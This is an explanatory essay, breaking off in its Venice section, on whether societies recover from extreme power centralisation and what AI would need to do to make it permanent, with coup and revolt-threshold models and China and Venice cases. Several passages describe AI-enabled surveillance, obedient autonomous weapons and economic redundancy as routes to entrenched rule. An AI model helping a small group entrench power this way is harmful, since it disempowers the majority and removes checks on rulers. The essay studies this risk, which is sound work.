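# Extreme centralisation of power: whether societies recover from it, and how capable AI would have to be to make it last

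## The two questions and the terms they need

Centralisation of power is the shift of decisions over a society to fewer people or organisations, such as a single person, a party, a company or a state. Every government centralises power to some degree, since it raises taxes and commands soldiers. Centralisation is extreme when a very small group decides all important matters and the majority cannot contest or reverse its decisions. Historians and political scientists have studied extreme centralisation mainly through monarchies, military juntas and one-party states. Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to study it too, because AI could do much of the work that rulers have always needed other people to do.

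The first question is whether power becomes self-sustaining once few enough people hold it, so that a society can no longer take it back. The second is what AI would have to be able to do before a ruler or small group could watch, persuade or coerce a whole society without its cooperation.

The questions belong together because past rulers could not rule alone. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Svolik argues that a dictator rarely controls enough resources to hold off the excluded majority unaided, and so takes on allies such as party officials, old elites or generals. Svolik calls these allies the ruling coalition, meaning the people whose support, added to the dictator's own power, is enough to keep the regime in power. Far more people carry out the orders. Big undertakings of any kind have needed large numbers of people. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile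 from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run.

People who carry out a ruler's orders can also refuse to. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another town, and the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days he was under arrest. If machines that follow orders had replaced the soldiers, the protests might have ended differently. The record of how past dictators fell would then be a poor guide to whether a dictator with such machines would fall.

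### Extreme centralisation, recovery and lock-in

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out its will despite resistance. Stead and Hobbs start from Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) and give a definition with three parts. First, AI lets a single actor or small group acquire a great deal of economic, political or military power, or power over what people know and believe. Second, the actor or group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that the new order reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that grew enormously rich from AI but left elections and courts as they were would meet only the first part.

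A person or group could acquire such power by having better access than others to the best AI models or the hardware that runs them. That hardware is already concentrated in a few companies. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A government could also acquire such power without exclusive access, by combining AI with its existing security apparatus.

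Two of the mechanisms for entrenchment that Stead and Hobbs list reduce rulers' dependence on other people. Under "unitary leadership", a head of state uses loyal AI systems to carry out decisions and no longer needs the officers and senior officials who could stage a coup. Under "human redundancy", automation removes the value of people's labour, military service and cooperation in government, all of which have given them a stake in their societies.

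The definition suits risk assessment but is awkward for history, because it settles in advance whether societies can recover. If an order counts as extreme only when nobody can reverse it, the comparison excludes every dictatorship that fell, along with the evidence on how societies regain power. It is better to define extreme centralisation as a condition in which the majority cannot undo what the rulers decide, and to treat whether that condition will last as a separate, empirical question.

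Recovery is the return of effective limits on the rulers. Replacing one ruler with another who has the same freedom of action does not count. The recovery threshold, if there is one, is the degree of centralisation beyond which the forces that would restore limits are weaker than the forces that entrench power. Lock-in is a stronger notion. It is a state of affairs that, once reached, is very likely to persist for a very long time. Some researchers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could lock in a political regime.

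Centralisation can do immense harm without lock-in. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its people. It puts the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia or forever at below 1%, based on an admittedly very simple calculation. That estimate covers only the most extreme outcome, so it provides little evidence about the odds of several decades of unaccountable rule.

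Scale matters too. Nearly all the historical cases are single countries or empires with neighbours. 80,000 Hours considers something larger, a few people making all the important decisions about the future, and observes that no institution today comes close to that, not even the most powerful government. Seizing one state would be a step towards that position, but might still leave a group far from it.

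### Rulers, regimes and forms of government

When people say that a dictatorship has fallen, they may mean that the ruler has gone, that the regime has gone, or that centralised government has ended altogether. A regime here means the rules, formal or informal, that determine which group leaders come from and who has influence over them. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, distinguish these three outcomes using data on 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010.

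Their examples illustrate the difference. Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, hoping to end the secular regime he led, but Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over and preserved it. Protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979 and ended his regime, but Muslim clerics then built a new autocracy under quite different rules. After Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January 2011, members of the elite who had supported him cooperated in a move towards democracy. Only Tunisia recovered in the full sense, though even there President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021.

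Iran's outcome is common. About 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War ended the regime, and more than half of those breakdowns led to another autocracy. Under a quarter of leadership changes therefore brought democracy.

Good scholars have drawn wrong conclusions by confusing the three levels. In a well-known study of democracy and development, Adam Przeworski and his coauthors concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues point out that the study measured unbroken stretches of autocracy, even when a stretch contained several regimes. A crisis that replaced one junta with another would not show up in such data. The study had found that crises do not raise the odds of democracy, which is a claim about recovery and not about how secure a given dictator is.

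Researchers also disagree on when one regime ends and the next begins. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single monarchy. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, use almost the same definition of a regime but a lower bar for change, and they split the period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953. Across the country-years that both data sets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes. A claim that regimes rarely last is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which count it uses.

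Recovery can also stop partway. Svolik distinguishes contested autocracy, in which a dictator's allies can still check him by threatening to remove him, from established autocracy, in which they no longer can. Stalin's rule after the purges was an established autocracy. Eleven years after his death, insiders removed Nikita Khrushchev and replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev. A few senior men could again limit the Soviet ruler, but ordinary citizens could not.

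### Sources of power and routes out of it

A ruler's hold on a society has several supports, which the sociologist Mann sorts into four kinds in *The Sources of Social Power*. Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature yields. Military power is the mobilisation of violence, which the University of Sussex's *Sources of power*, summarising Mann's scheme, describes as the bluntest form of power. Political power is the regulation of life across a territory from a centre, which today chiefly means the state. Mann holds that the four are partly independent and that no single one can determine the overall structure of a society. Each can also be converted into the others. *Who Rules America*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff's website, compares power to energy in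 the natural sciences, which also has no primary form. A would-be autocrat can therefore use money to buy an army, but an opponent who starts with a following and no money may end up with both.

Concentrated rule has ended by five main routes:

- Foreign powers defeat or occupy the country, as they did Nazi Germany and imperial Japan.
- The ruler dies or steps down and the successor cannot or will not keep the system as it was, as when the Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.
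- Social or technical change moves wealth and influence to people outside the ruling circle, as printing helped to shift power from the church towards city merchants.
- Insiders defect and remove the ruler, as Brezhnev's faction did in 1964.
- A mass uprising makes the country ungovernable, as in Romania.

Regime insiders remove dictators far more often than popular uprisings do. Svolik studied leaders of dictatorships who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process, and established how 303 of them left. Regime insiders removed 205, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. These figures count exits of rulers, though, so one general replacing another counts as much as a revolution.

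The figures also don't show that once a dictator has become an established autocrat, his allies can no longer credibly threaten him, which largely rules out the most common way dictators lose power. Svolik's examples are Saddam Hussein, whom a foreign occupier removed, Muammar Qaddafi, who fell to an uprising, and Stalin, who died of a stroke. This matters for the recovery threshold because, on this account, more centralisation leaves fewer ways out, and those that remain are violent or depend on the ruler's health. Geddes and colleagues add preliminary evidence that countries are less likely to become democracies after a dictator with wide personal discretion, and also less likely when force or violence ended the dictatorship.

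Kendall-Taylor and Frantz conclude in *When Dictators Die* that a dictator's death in office, unlike most leadership transitions, rarely opens the way to a change of regime. They studied all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012, and in 87% of cases the regime was still intact through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a news report on the research. Geddes and colleagues estimate that dictatorships have survived only about half the time after leaders fell from power in other ways. Part of the gap may arise because leaders who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, against seven for those who left in other ways, as an article on the politics site Good Authority reports. A system that has lasted 16 years has already shown some strength. Djuve and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 1,900 regimes since 1789. A leader's natural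 death was the least common way for a regime to break down, while coups and changes guided by the incumbents themselves were the most common.

Social and technical change is harder to see in these data. Coders record the process that ended a regime, such as a coup or a managed liberalisation, but not the slow shifts in wealth or belief that led to it. The absence of these shifts from the counts is not evidence that they matter less.

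### What AI would have to take over

Keeping a society under control involves three functions that have so far needed many willing people. Surveillance is finding out who opposes the rulers and what those opponents plan. Persuasion is bringing people to accept the rulers, or at least to doubt that resistance is worthwhile. Coercion is the use or threat of force against those who resist anyway. Each function has a capability threshold, the level of AI ability at which it no longer needs willing people. The functions only partly match Mann's sources. Persuasion draws on ideological power and coercion on military power, while surveillance is mostly done by a state's administration.

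80,000 Hours thinks surveillance technology could make organised resistance impossible and autonomous weapons could put whole armies under one person's control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this prospect in the case of a small group that seizes power. 80,000 Hours also says that new technology could help opponents share information. It is less sure about persuasion in its other profile, since people's defences against manipulation may already be quite good.

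A fourth link is rulers' economic dependence on their people, which works even when nobody is protesting. Governments depend on taxes, and healthier, more contented people are more productive and less likely to rebel, so a government has selfish reasons to look after them. 80,000 Hours argues that this incentive would disappear if automation made most people economically irrelevant and AI companies supplied the vast majority of public revenue. Strikes would also lose their force, because workers would have no valuable labour to withhold.

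The four links can break at different times. A police force that can identify every dissident by computer still needs officers to make the arrests, and a state with automated weapons may still depend on taxes from human work. Even a ruler who no longer needed people at home would face foreign rivals, unless those rivals had fallen far behind in AI or one power already dominated the world.

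## What a point of no return would be: three models

People who warn of a point of no return mean different things by it. They may mean that a society's yearly chance of recovery has fallen to zero, that the people around a ruler have lost the means to remove him, or that a revolt can no longer start. Each idea has a simple model, and the threshold differs from model to model.

### Rates of falling and recovering

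Imagine a large number of societies, each either free or "fallen", meaning under extreme centralisation. Every year a fraction *a* of the free societies fall and a fraction *b* of the fallen ones recover. If *x* is the share that is currently fallen, the yearly flow into that group is *a*(1 − *x*) and the flow out of it is *bx*. The share stops changing when the flows are equal, at *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

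Suppose *a* is 1%, so that a free society lasts 100 years on average. The table shows the long-run result at four recovery rates. The last column shows the result if better safeguards halved the rate at which societies fall. These rates are illustrations, not estimates of how often broken-down democracies have recovered.

| Recovery rate per year | Average wait for recovery | Long-run share fallen if 1% fall each year | Long-run share fallen if 0.5% fall each year |
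|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 years | 25% | 14% |
| 1.5% | 67 years | 40% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 91% | 83% |
| 0 | never | 100% | 100% |

Halving the rate at which societies fall helps a good deal when recovery takes decades, but makes little difference when it takes a thousand years. If no society ever recovers, they all fall eventually, and halving the rate only delays this. Half of them fall within about 138 years instead of 69. In the long run only the ratio of the rates of falling and recovery matters, so reducing the rate of falling to zero would be just as decisive as reducing the rate of recovery to zero. But nobody knows how to write a constitution that can never fail, whereas some researchers fear a regime that never ends. The rate of recovery therefore deserves more attention than the rate of falling.

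The share of societies that are free at a given moment is weak evidence of how often societies fall or recover. In the long run, a quarter will be fallen whether the yearly rates of falling and recovery are 1% and 3% or 0.1% and 0.3%, but a fallen society waits an average of 33 years to recover in the first case and 333 in the second. Researchers therefore have to count both falls and recoveries. Haggard and Kaufman (2025), in *Democratization during the Third Wave*, point out that the net growth in the number of democracies during the Third Wave, the spread of democracy that began in the 1970s, hid a small but steady stream of reversions to authoritarian rule.

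If both rates are constant and above zero, there is no point of no return, because the share of fallen societies drifts to the same value wherever it starts. But the recovery rate probably isn't constant. Free countries shelter exiles, pressure dictators and sometimes defeat them in war, so recovery may be harder when few free countries remain. Suppose the recovery rate is 3% while most societies are free and 0.1% once most have fallen. The share of fallen societies then drifts down to 25% if it starts at 40%, but climbs to 91% if it starts at 60%. A war or a wave of coups that pushed the share from 40% to 60% would have lasting effects even if its causes soon went away.

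An average can also hide a small number of permanent cases. Suppose that each year 3% of fallen societies recover and another 0.1% become locked in for good. Only about one fall in 31 would then end in lock-in, so the record of recoveries would look reassuring. But because societies would keep falling, a free society would end up locked in after about 4,100 years on average. This risk hardly matters for the politics of this century, but matters a great deal to anyone concerned with the very long run.

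Recoveries are also not independent of each other. In *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship*, McFaul counts 28 states, most of them new, that abandoned communism after 1989. If the states they came from had each had a separate 3% chance of exit per year, so many exits in so short a time would have been practically impossible. When exits cluster, several decades without one are weak evidence that the exit rate is low, because regimes that depend on the same patron may all survive until the patron fails. McFaul adds that abandoning communism only sometimes led to democracy, so counting exits would overstate recovery.

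### When a ruler's allies can no longer remove him

*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models the struggle for power inside a regime, which the rates leave out. A dictator and his ruling coalition have to share power, and only a credible threat of violence can back up either side's influence. The dictator can use his position to take more power at his allies' expense, and they can try to deter him by threatening a coup. That threat works in a contested autocracy but no longer works in an established one.

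An invented example shows how a ruler gets from one to the other. Suppose a country has ten regiments. The ruler commands four and his generals command six. Each regiment is worth 10 units of wealth and influence to whoever commands it. If the generals attempt a coup, they take all 100 units if they win and are imprisoned or shot if they lose, which they value at −50.

With six regiments, the generals have a two-thirds chance of winning, so the expected value of a coup is ⅔ × 100 − ⅓ × 50 = 50. They already have 60, so they leave the ruler alone. If he moved to take two of their regiments, they would be left with only 40, and a coup would become the better choice. A ruler who understands this does not openly try to take them.

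Suppose he gets the two regiments anyway, by quietly promoting a cousin and a son-in-law. The generals have four regiments left and only a 30% chance of winning, so a coup is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5. That is worse than losing everything they still have, so they will give in to the next demand and every one after it. The point of no return was somewhere between six regiments and four, and the generals passed it while they still commanded 40% of the army.

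A ruler can therefore cross the recovery threshold without any dramatic event, through secrecy or luck, since even with the generals' good odds he would win one time in three. Resistance is also most valuable early on, when the ruler's demands still look modest and a coup still looks like an overreaction.

Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved overt violence. In Svolik's count of how 303 dictators lost power, insiders removed 205. If a ruler prevented removal by insiders and nothing else changed, his yearly risk of being ousted would fall by about two-thirds. Cutting the recovery rate by that much, from 3% to 1%, would double the long-run share of fallen societies from 25% to 50%. The true effect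 on recovery is surely smaller, because a coup often just installs another autocrat.

The count alone can't prove that the threshold exists, since it pools rulers on both sides of it. A better test would compare the yearly risk of removal before and after a ruler consolidates power. To avoid circular reasoning, it would need to identify consolidation by something other than the ruler's survival, such as whether he can dismiss the defence minister and the chief of police at will.

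Even where the threshold is real, its effect may last no longer than the ruler. In an article on types of autocracy, PRI (2022) describes research on China's leadership after the death of Mao Zedong, who had held highly personal power. Senior figures with their own experience and networks of loyalty set up a power-sharing arrangement that lasted for more than three decades. Senior officials could again limit the leader's power, but ordinary citizens still had no way to remove the party.

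### Why some revolts spread and others stall

Citizens are a separate check on rulers, but they have difficulty coordinating. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending. They don't consider the benefits of a new government, because one person's stand makes almost no difference to whether the government falls.

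Let *x* be a person's private preference, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition, and let *S* be the share of people they expect to side with the opposition. In Kuran's model the person sides openly with the opposition if

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

Here *F* and *f* are the social rewards for backing the opposition and the government, and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest. Each reward grows with support for that side. As *S* rises, the left-hand side grows and the right-hand side shrinks, so the person switches at some level of opposition. That level is their threshold, a concept the sociologist Granovetter (1978) had applied to riots. People join a riot more readily as it grows, partly because the police are less likely to catch any one of them.

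In a hypothetical group of ten people, each person will revolt once a certain share of the group has done so. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person with a threshold of 0 starts alone, which puts 10% in revolt. Everyone else needs at least 20%, so nothing more happens. But if one person's threshold falls from 20% to 10%, perhaps because the police have arrested her brother, she joins and brings the total to 20%. That is enough for the next person to join, which makes 30%, and so on up to 90%. The last person stays at home because his threshold is 100%.

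The average threshold in the group has fallen from 47% to 46%, a change that even an honest opinion poll would barely register. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a more extreme pair of crowds that Granovetter used. In a crowd of 100 with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 other people, everybody joins. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2, only the instigator acts. For a revolt to reach everyone, the number of people willing to act when *L* others have acted must exceed *L* at every step from zero to the last.

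This helps to explain why revolutions surprise the people best placed to foresee them. Kuran recounts that the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before he left Iran. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, by Kuran's account, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would fall. Speaking in Switzerland in early 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. Within weeks, rumours of a food shortage, a lockout of 20,000 workers and a march for Women's Day brought people onto the streets of Petrograd on the same day, along with off-duty soldiers looking for a distraction. The Romanov dynasty fell within four days. The tsar's experienced regiments were at the front, and discipline among the recruits who had replaced them collapsed when they met the crowds.

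Thresholds depend on what people can see others doing. Regular demonstrations, like those in Leipzig in 1989, let people see turnout grow each week. Success in one country also emboldened protesters in others that year, according to *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, a blog summary of Kuran's later article on Eastern Europe. Soldiers can tip in the same way. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that soldiers may enforce a regime they dislike because each expects the others to do so, which is one reason why replacing them with obedient AI would matter.

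Kuran's model also gives a precise meaning to a point of no return. In one of his examples, if people expect more than 20% of society to join the opposition, it grows until everyone has switched, and below that level it shrinks to nothing. That regime looks solid, but a modest shock can bring it down. In another example, support for the government is the only stable outcome. Even if people expected 70% of society to side with the opposition, only 20% would do so, and the movement would shrink to nothing. No spark, however large, could start a revolution there. A society would cross the recovery threshold when it moved from the first condition to the second.

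Surveillance could push it across. In the ten-person group where 90% revolt, police can prevent the whole uprising by detaining the one person with a threshold of 0, because the next person is waiting for somebody else to start. They don't need to change anyone's opinion or fight a crowd. Cameras that identify everyone at a protest would also weaken the safety in numbers that Granovetter described. A government can't imprison 90% of its people in a day, but if it survives the day, it can use the recordings to arrest them one at a time. People who know this will wait for a larger crowd before they join, so every threshold rises.

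Small improvements in these tools could have large effects. Slantchev and Matush (2019) argue that even moderate changes in a government's capacity to repress might lead to drastic reversals in policy. Loosening repression may also have large effects. According to Kuran, it gave the French and Iranian revolutions much of their impetus. In Iran, the Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed open trials for some civilians, partly to head off American criticism.

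Blocking the first steps once isn't enough, though. Macy and Evtushenko replaced fixed thresholds with probabilities, so that people occasionally act too early or fail to act when they normally would. At one of the noise levels they used, a person whose threshold is ten percentage points above current turnout still joins about 12% of the time at each step. In the stalled ten-person group, there is then about a 22% chance per step that at least one of the two people waiting for 20% turnout joins early. Macy and Evtushenko found that such accidents can set off revolts that no one would expect from the average level of discontent, and that chance matters much more in larger groups. A surveillance system therefore has to keep stopping accidental instigators as well as known dissidents.

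### Telling a threshold from a slow recovery

If regimes of a given kind have a constant 3% chance of ending each year, about one in ten will last 75 years, and at 1% nearly half will. Out of thirty such regimes, an observer should therefore expect at least a few to last that long, and to look permanent to the people who live under them, even if no threshold exists.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines an institution's stability by what a hyper-informed observer would predict after watching millions of similar civilisations. Historians have only one world to observe, and they would need about 3,000 country-years without a single recovery, such as thirty regimes each lasting a century, to rule out an annual recovery rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence. No historical record can show that the rate is exactly zero, so the case for true permanence has to rest on an argument about mechanisms,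 such as why no successor, general or crowd could ever undo the system.

Evidence for a threshold short of permanence is easier to imagine. Recessions, lost wars and succession crises hit regimes of all kinds. If limits on moderately centralised rulers were often restored after such shocks, but almost never above a certain level of centralisation, that would suggest a threshold. If the recovery rate instead fell smoothly as centralisation increased, that would suggest that more centralisation makes recovery less likely, without any particular point of no return. The comparison would have to allow for other differences, since the most centralised countries may also have been poorer or more isolated beforehand.

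The fate of partial gains also helps distinguish slow recovery from a point of no return. Where recovery is slow, a newspaper that wins some freedom or a court that rules against the police tends to keep what it has won, and the next gain builds on it. Beyond a threshold, rulers reverse such gains and the society slides back. If there is such a threshold, two protests of nearly the same size should have very different aftermaths when one falls just short of the tipping point and the other just passes it. Emergency powers that outlived the emergency, in a country that would never have granted them in peacetime, would also be evidence of a threshold.

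A falling exit rate is weaker evidence than it seems that dictatorships become harder to remove over time, because the rate also falls as fragile regimes end and sturdy ones remain. If 50 of 100 dictatorships are fragile, with a 10% chance of ending each year, and the other 50 are sturdy, with a 1% chance, then 5.5% of them end in the first year. After 30 years, about two fragile and 37 sturdy ones remain, and the yearly rate is 1.5%, even though each regime's own chance of ending has stayed the same.

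Survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted, makes this worse. Suppose ten new dictatorships appear every decade, nine of which last ten years and one of which lasts a hundred. At any moment there will be nine short-lived dictatorships and ten long-lived ones. Someone who studied only existing dictatorships would conclude that most last a century, even though nine out of ten last only ten years.

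Kuran cites the economist Gordon Tullock, who observed in 1987 that even a very badly run dictatorship usually has no natural end if its elite does not split. Tullock's examples were Albania and North Korea. Communist rule in Albania ended within about five years, while the North Korean regime is still in power. Tullock's condition about elites may well be right, but it was hard to know in 1987 which elite would stay united. Anyone who now draws lessons only from North Korea leaves out Albania, where the regime fell.

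Studies of revolutions have the opposite bias. Kuran notes that after a government falls, people exaggerate how early they turned against it, and its collapse comes to seem inevitable. Historians then have plenty of grievances to cite as causes. Equally bitter grievances may have existed in countries where nobody started a protest. Data sets seldom include a protest that one person starts and the police end the same afternoon, so nobody knows how often revolts stall.

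## Centralised rule that lasted for centuries: imperial China and Venice

Imperial China and the Venetian Republic are famous partly because they lasted, so they are poor evidence of how often centralised rule survives. Both left centuries of records of who held power and how people lost it, which makes them better evidence of how such rule survives.

### Insecure emperors and a durable empire

The Qin dynasty unified China in 221 BCE, and the last dynasty fell after the revolution of 1911. The political scientist Wang, in *What Can the Chinese Communist Party Learn from Chinese Emperors?*, counts 282 emperors and 49 dynasties in that time. The dynasties lasted 70 years on average, which adds up to about 3,400 years of rule in a period of about 2,100, because rival dynasties often held different parts of China at once. The empire broke up repeatedly, once for about three centuries, and each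 time somebody rebuilt it.

Only 152 of the 282 emperors died naturally on the throne. Members of the elite murdered, deposed or forced out 76, while civil wars brought down another 32 and foreign wars just seven. Elites also brought down most of the dynasties. Liu Bang, who founded the Han dynasty, had been a patrol officer under the Qin, and the founder of the Tang had been a governor under the dynasty he replaced. Peasant leaders became famous but seldom won. *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin, 2026) covers a wider group of 1,948 rulers, including those of many small states, and finds that 35.7% died unnaturally. Peasant uprisings caused 1.4% of those deaths.

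A form of rule can evidently last even when no ruler is secure. China changed rulers often but very rarely recovered from centralised rule. The rebels who won had usually served the old government and wanted to run it, not to limit it. When Liu Bang's troops entered the Qin capital, one of his advisers, a former magistrate's secretary, went straight for the maps in the palace. The economist Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, adds that each new dynasty could rebuild a system of land taxes, which gave a victorious general a way to pay his army.

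### How emperors became safer

Emperors came closest to facing lasting limits under the Tang dynasty (618–907). Wang (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, describes an aristocracy of several hundred noble clans, linked by marriage, whose chief councillor was almost the emperor's equal. The clans could act together, and coups toppled five of the twelve late Tang emperors. In Svolik's terms, this was a contested autocracy.

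In the late ninth century, a rebellion led by a salt merchant physically destroyed the aristocracy. After the Song dynasty began in 960, its emperors expanded the civil service examinations, which recruited officials by competition from gentry families scattered across the empire. According to Wang, these officials had few ties to one another and found it hard to unite against the throne. The share of emperors deposed by elites rose to almost half in the late Tang and fell markedly from the Song onwards.

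Making emperors safer also weakened the state. Wang calls this trade-off the sovereign's dilemma: an elite united enough to strengthen the state is also united enough to overthrow its ruler. Emperor Shenzong of the Song dynasty (reigned 1067–1085) promoted reformers to strengthen the army against nomads, but on a minister's advice he also kept their opponents in office so that each camp would check the other. The reforms suffered, and the dynasty later lost the north to invaders. Taxes fell from over 15% of the economy in the early Song to almost 1% under the Qing, the last dynasty. Late emperors had little to fear from their officials, but also little control over distant villages. A ruler who could tax and police a country without relying on a capable elite would avoid the dilemma.

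The historian Tackett (2024), in a review also titled *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, accepts much of this but disputes the data behind it. Wang argues that marriages tied the Tang aristocracy to families all over the empire. Tackett checked a sample of the records and found that Wang had placed many relatives in their clans' ancestral towns, although the families had moved to the capital region generations earlier. Tackett also dates the turn to local marriages and interests to the Southern Song, after 1127. If that is right, emperors became safer while officials still belonged to a national elite, so the scattering of the elite can't be the whole explanation.

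The evidence that examinations kept emperors on the throne is also thin. Yasheng Huang compared average reigns before and after the exams began and found that they rose from 16 years to 25. But as the website *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World* points out, the comparison reduces each dynasty to a single average, so it rests on only 13 numbers. It gives one usurper's 16 years the same weight as the 267 years of the Qing.

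Family arrangements may have mattered as much. *Sons and Lovers* (Wang 2018), a study of more than 1,000 monarchs between 1000 and 1800, found that Chinese rulers stayed in power longer than European ones and attributed much of the Chinese rulers' survival to marriage and inheritance customs. Emperors could have many wives and concubines, so they rarely lacked a son and could choose the most capable one. Wang also found that emperors who had named a successor were 64% less likely to lose the throne by force, though a secure emperor may also have found it easier to name one.

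### Why no second Rome arose in Europe

Around the year 1, China and Europe each had a huge empire. Both empires later collapsed, but only the Chinese one came back. In *Escape from Rome*, the historian Scheidel measures the difference by the share of a region's people who lived under its most populous state. Rome ruled more than 80% of Europe's population, and no later power ruled more than about 20%.

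Scheidel counts people rather than land because land area can be misleading. By his figures, Russia held half of Europe's land in 1815 but only a quarter of its people. A quarter is above the 20% ceiling, so that ceiling is approximate. Most of the early population numbers are modern estimates, which Scheidel warns are very rough, but an error of a few percentage points would hardly matter to a gap as large as that between 80% and 20%.

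Scheidel examines seven occasions when somebody might have rebuilt an empire on Rome's scale, from the eastern Roman attempt to retake the west in the sixth century to Napoleon, and concludes that none came close. One obstacle, Koyama notes, was that the Roman tax system gradually disappeared in western Europe, so rulers there had to bargain with their nobles for money and soldiers. Later, any king who looked likely to dominate the continent faced a coalition of the others. Europe's division had become self-reinforcing, much as China's unity had. Most Europeans still lived under kings they could not remove, but the bargaining between rulers and nobles helped to produce representative assemblies.

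Scheidel argues that geography underlies these causes, above all distance from the Eurasian steppe. Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, explains the mechanism. Nomads on the steppe had plentiful horses, and nearly every man could fight. They raided farming societies, which had to unite into larger states to defend themselves. Those richer states gave the nomads a reason to form larger confederations. All but one of China's unifications began in the north or northwest, near the steppe, even though the Yangtze delta had better farmland. Western Europe was too far from the steppe to face the same steady pressure.

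Other writers stress mountains and coastlines, but Turchin replies that mountains divide China more than the plain from France to Russia. Scheidel thinks the terrain mattered somewhat, but that the steppe mattered more. His discussion of the steppe draws heavily on research by Turchin and colleagues, so their agreement on it is not independent confirmation.

If they are right, China is weaker evidence for a point of no return than it first appears. Its empire may have kept coming back because of a threat across the border, and not because centralised power had disabled everyone who might have resisted it. Foreign competition would then have repeatedly pushed the Chinese towards a single state, even though in Europe it stopped any one state from absorbing the rest.

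### How Venice's merchants closed the Great Council

Venice is a more direct example of how a group can entrench itself. In 1032 merchants enriched by long-distance trade ended the de facto hereditary rule of the doge, the head of state, and in 1172 they won a parliament, the Great Council. Poorer men could still rise through a contract called the colleganza, which let a traveller without capital take an investor's money or goods abroad and keep a share of the profit.

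In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, the economists Puga and Trefler measured how open the Council was, using 8,178 names from its lists. Of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s, while 50 new families had joined, most of them in trade. Even the Faliers, who had produced two doges, fell from sixth place to seventeenth by number of seats.

The established families responded by trying to make their seats permanent. Four motions failed, but on 28 February 1297 the Council adopted a rule that let recent members return almost automatically and made entry harder for everyone else. By 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had sat. The share of families dropping out of the Council each year fell from about 1.2% before the closure to 0.14% afterwards.

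Some Venetians fought back. In 1300 a popular commoner and 11 associates forced their way into the Council chamber, apparently to murder several members, but someone had overheard the plot, and the authorities executed all 12 that night. An armed rising in 1310 failed after a defector revealed it and a storm cut communications between the two groups of rebels. Historians disagree about whether the rebels of 1310 opposed the closure or were pursuing private feuds. The rising frightened the nobles into setting up the Council of Ten, a secret body that hunted down the rebels and later acquired its own police force.

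The nobles also won over people who might have led the next revolt by giving them seats on the Great Council. Of the 257 families on the council in 1323, 107 had held no seats in the years just before the closure. The council grew from about 415 members to about 950.

Once the nobility was secure, it also closed off the best trade. From the 1320s the state auctioned the use of its merchant galleys, which carried the most valuable goods, and only nobles could bid. A law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Puga and Trefler searched 2,833 commercial documents for colleganza contracts and checked whether each contract involved a commoner, meaning someone whose family had no members in the Council.

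| Period | Surviving colleganza contracts | Share involving a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3% |

The last figure represents a single contract. The samples are small, and different notaries may have had different customers. But the share also fell in the papers of one notary who worked both before and after 1324, from 7 of 44 contracts to 1 of 34. Commoners could still trade bulk goods on less profitable routes.

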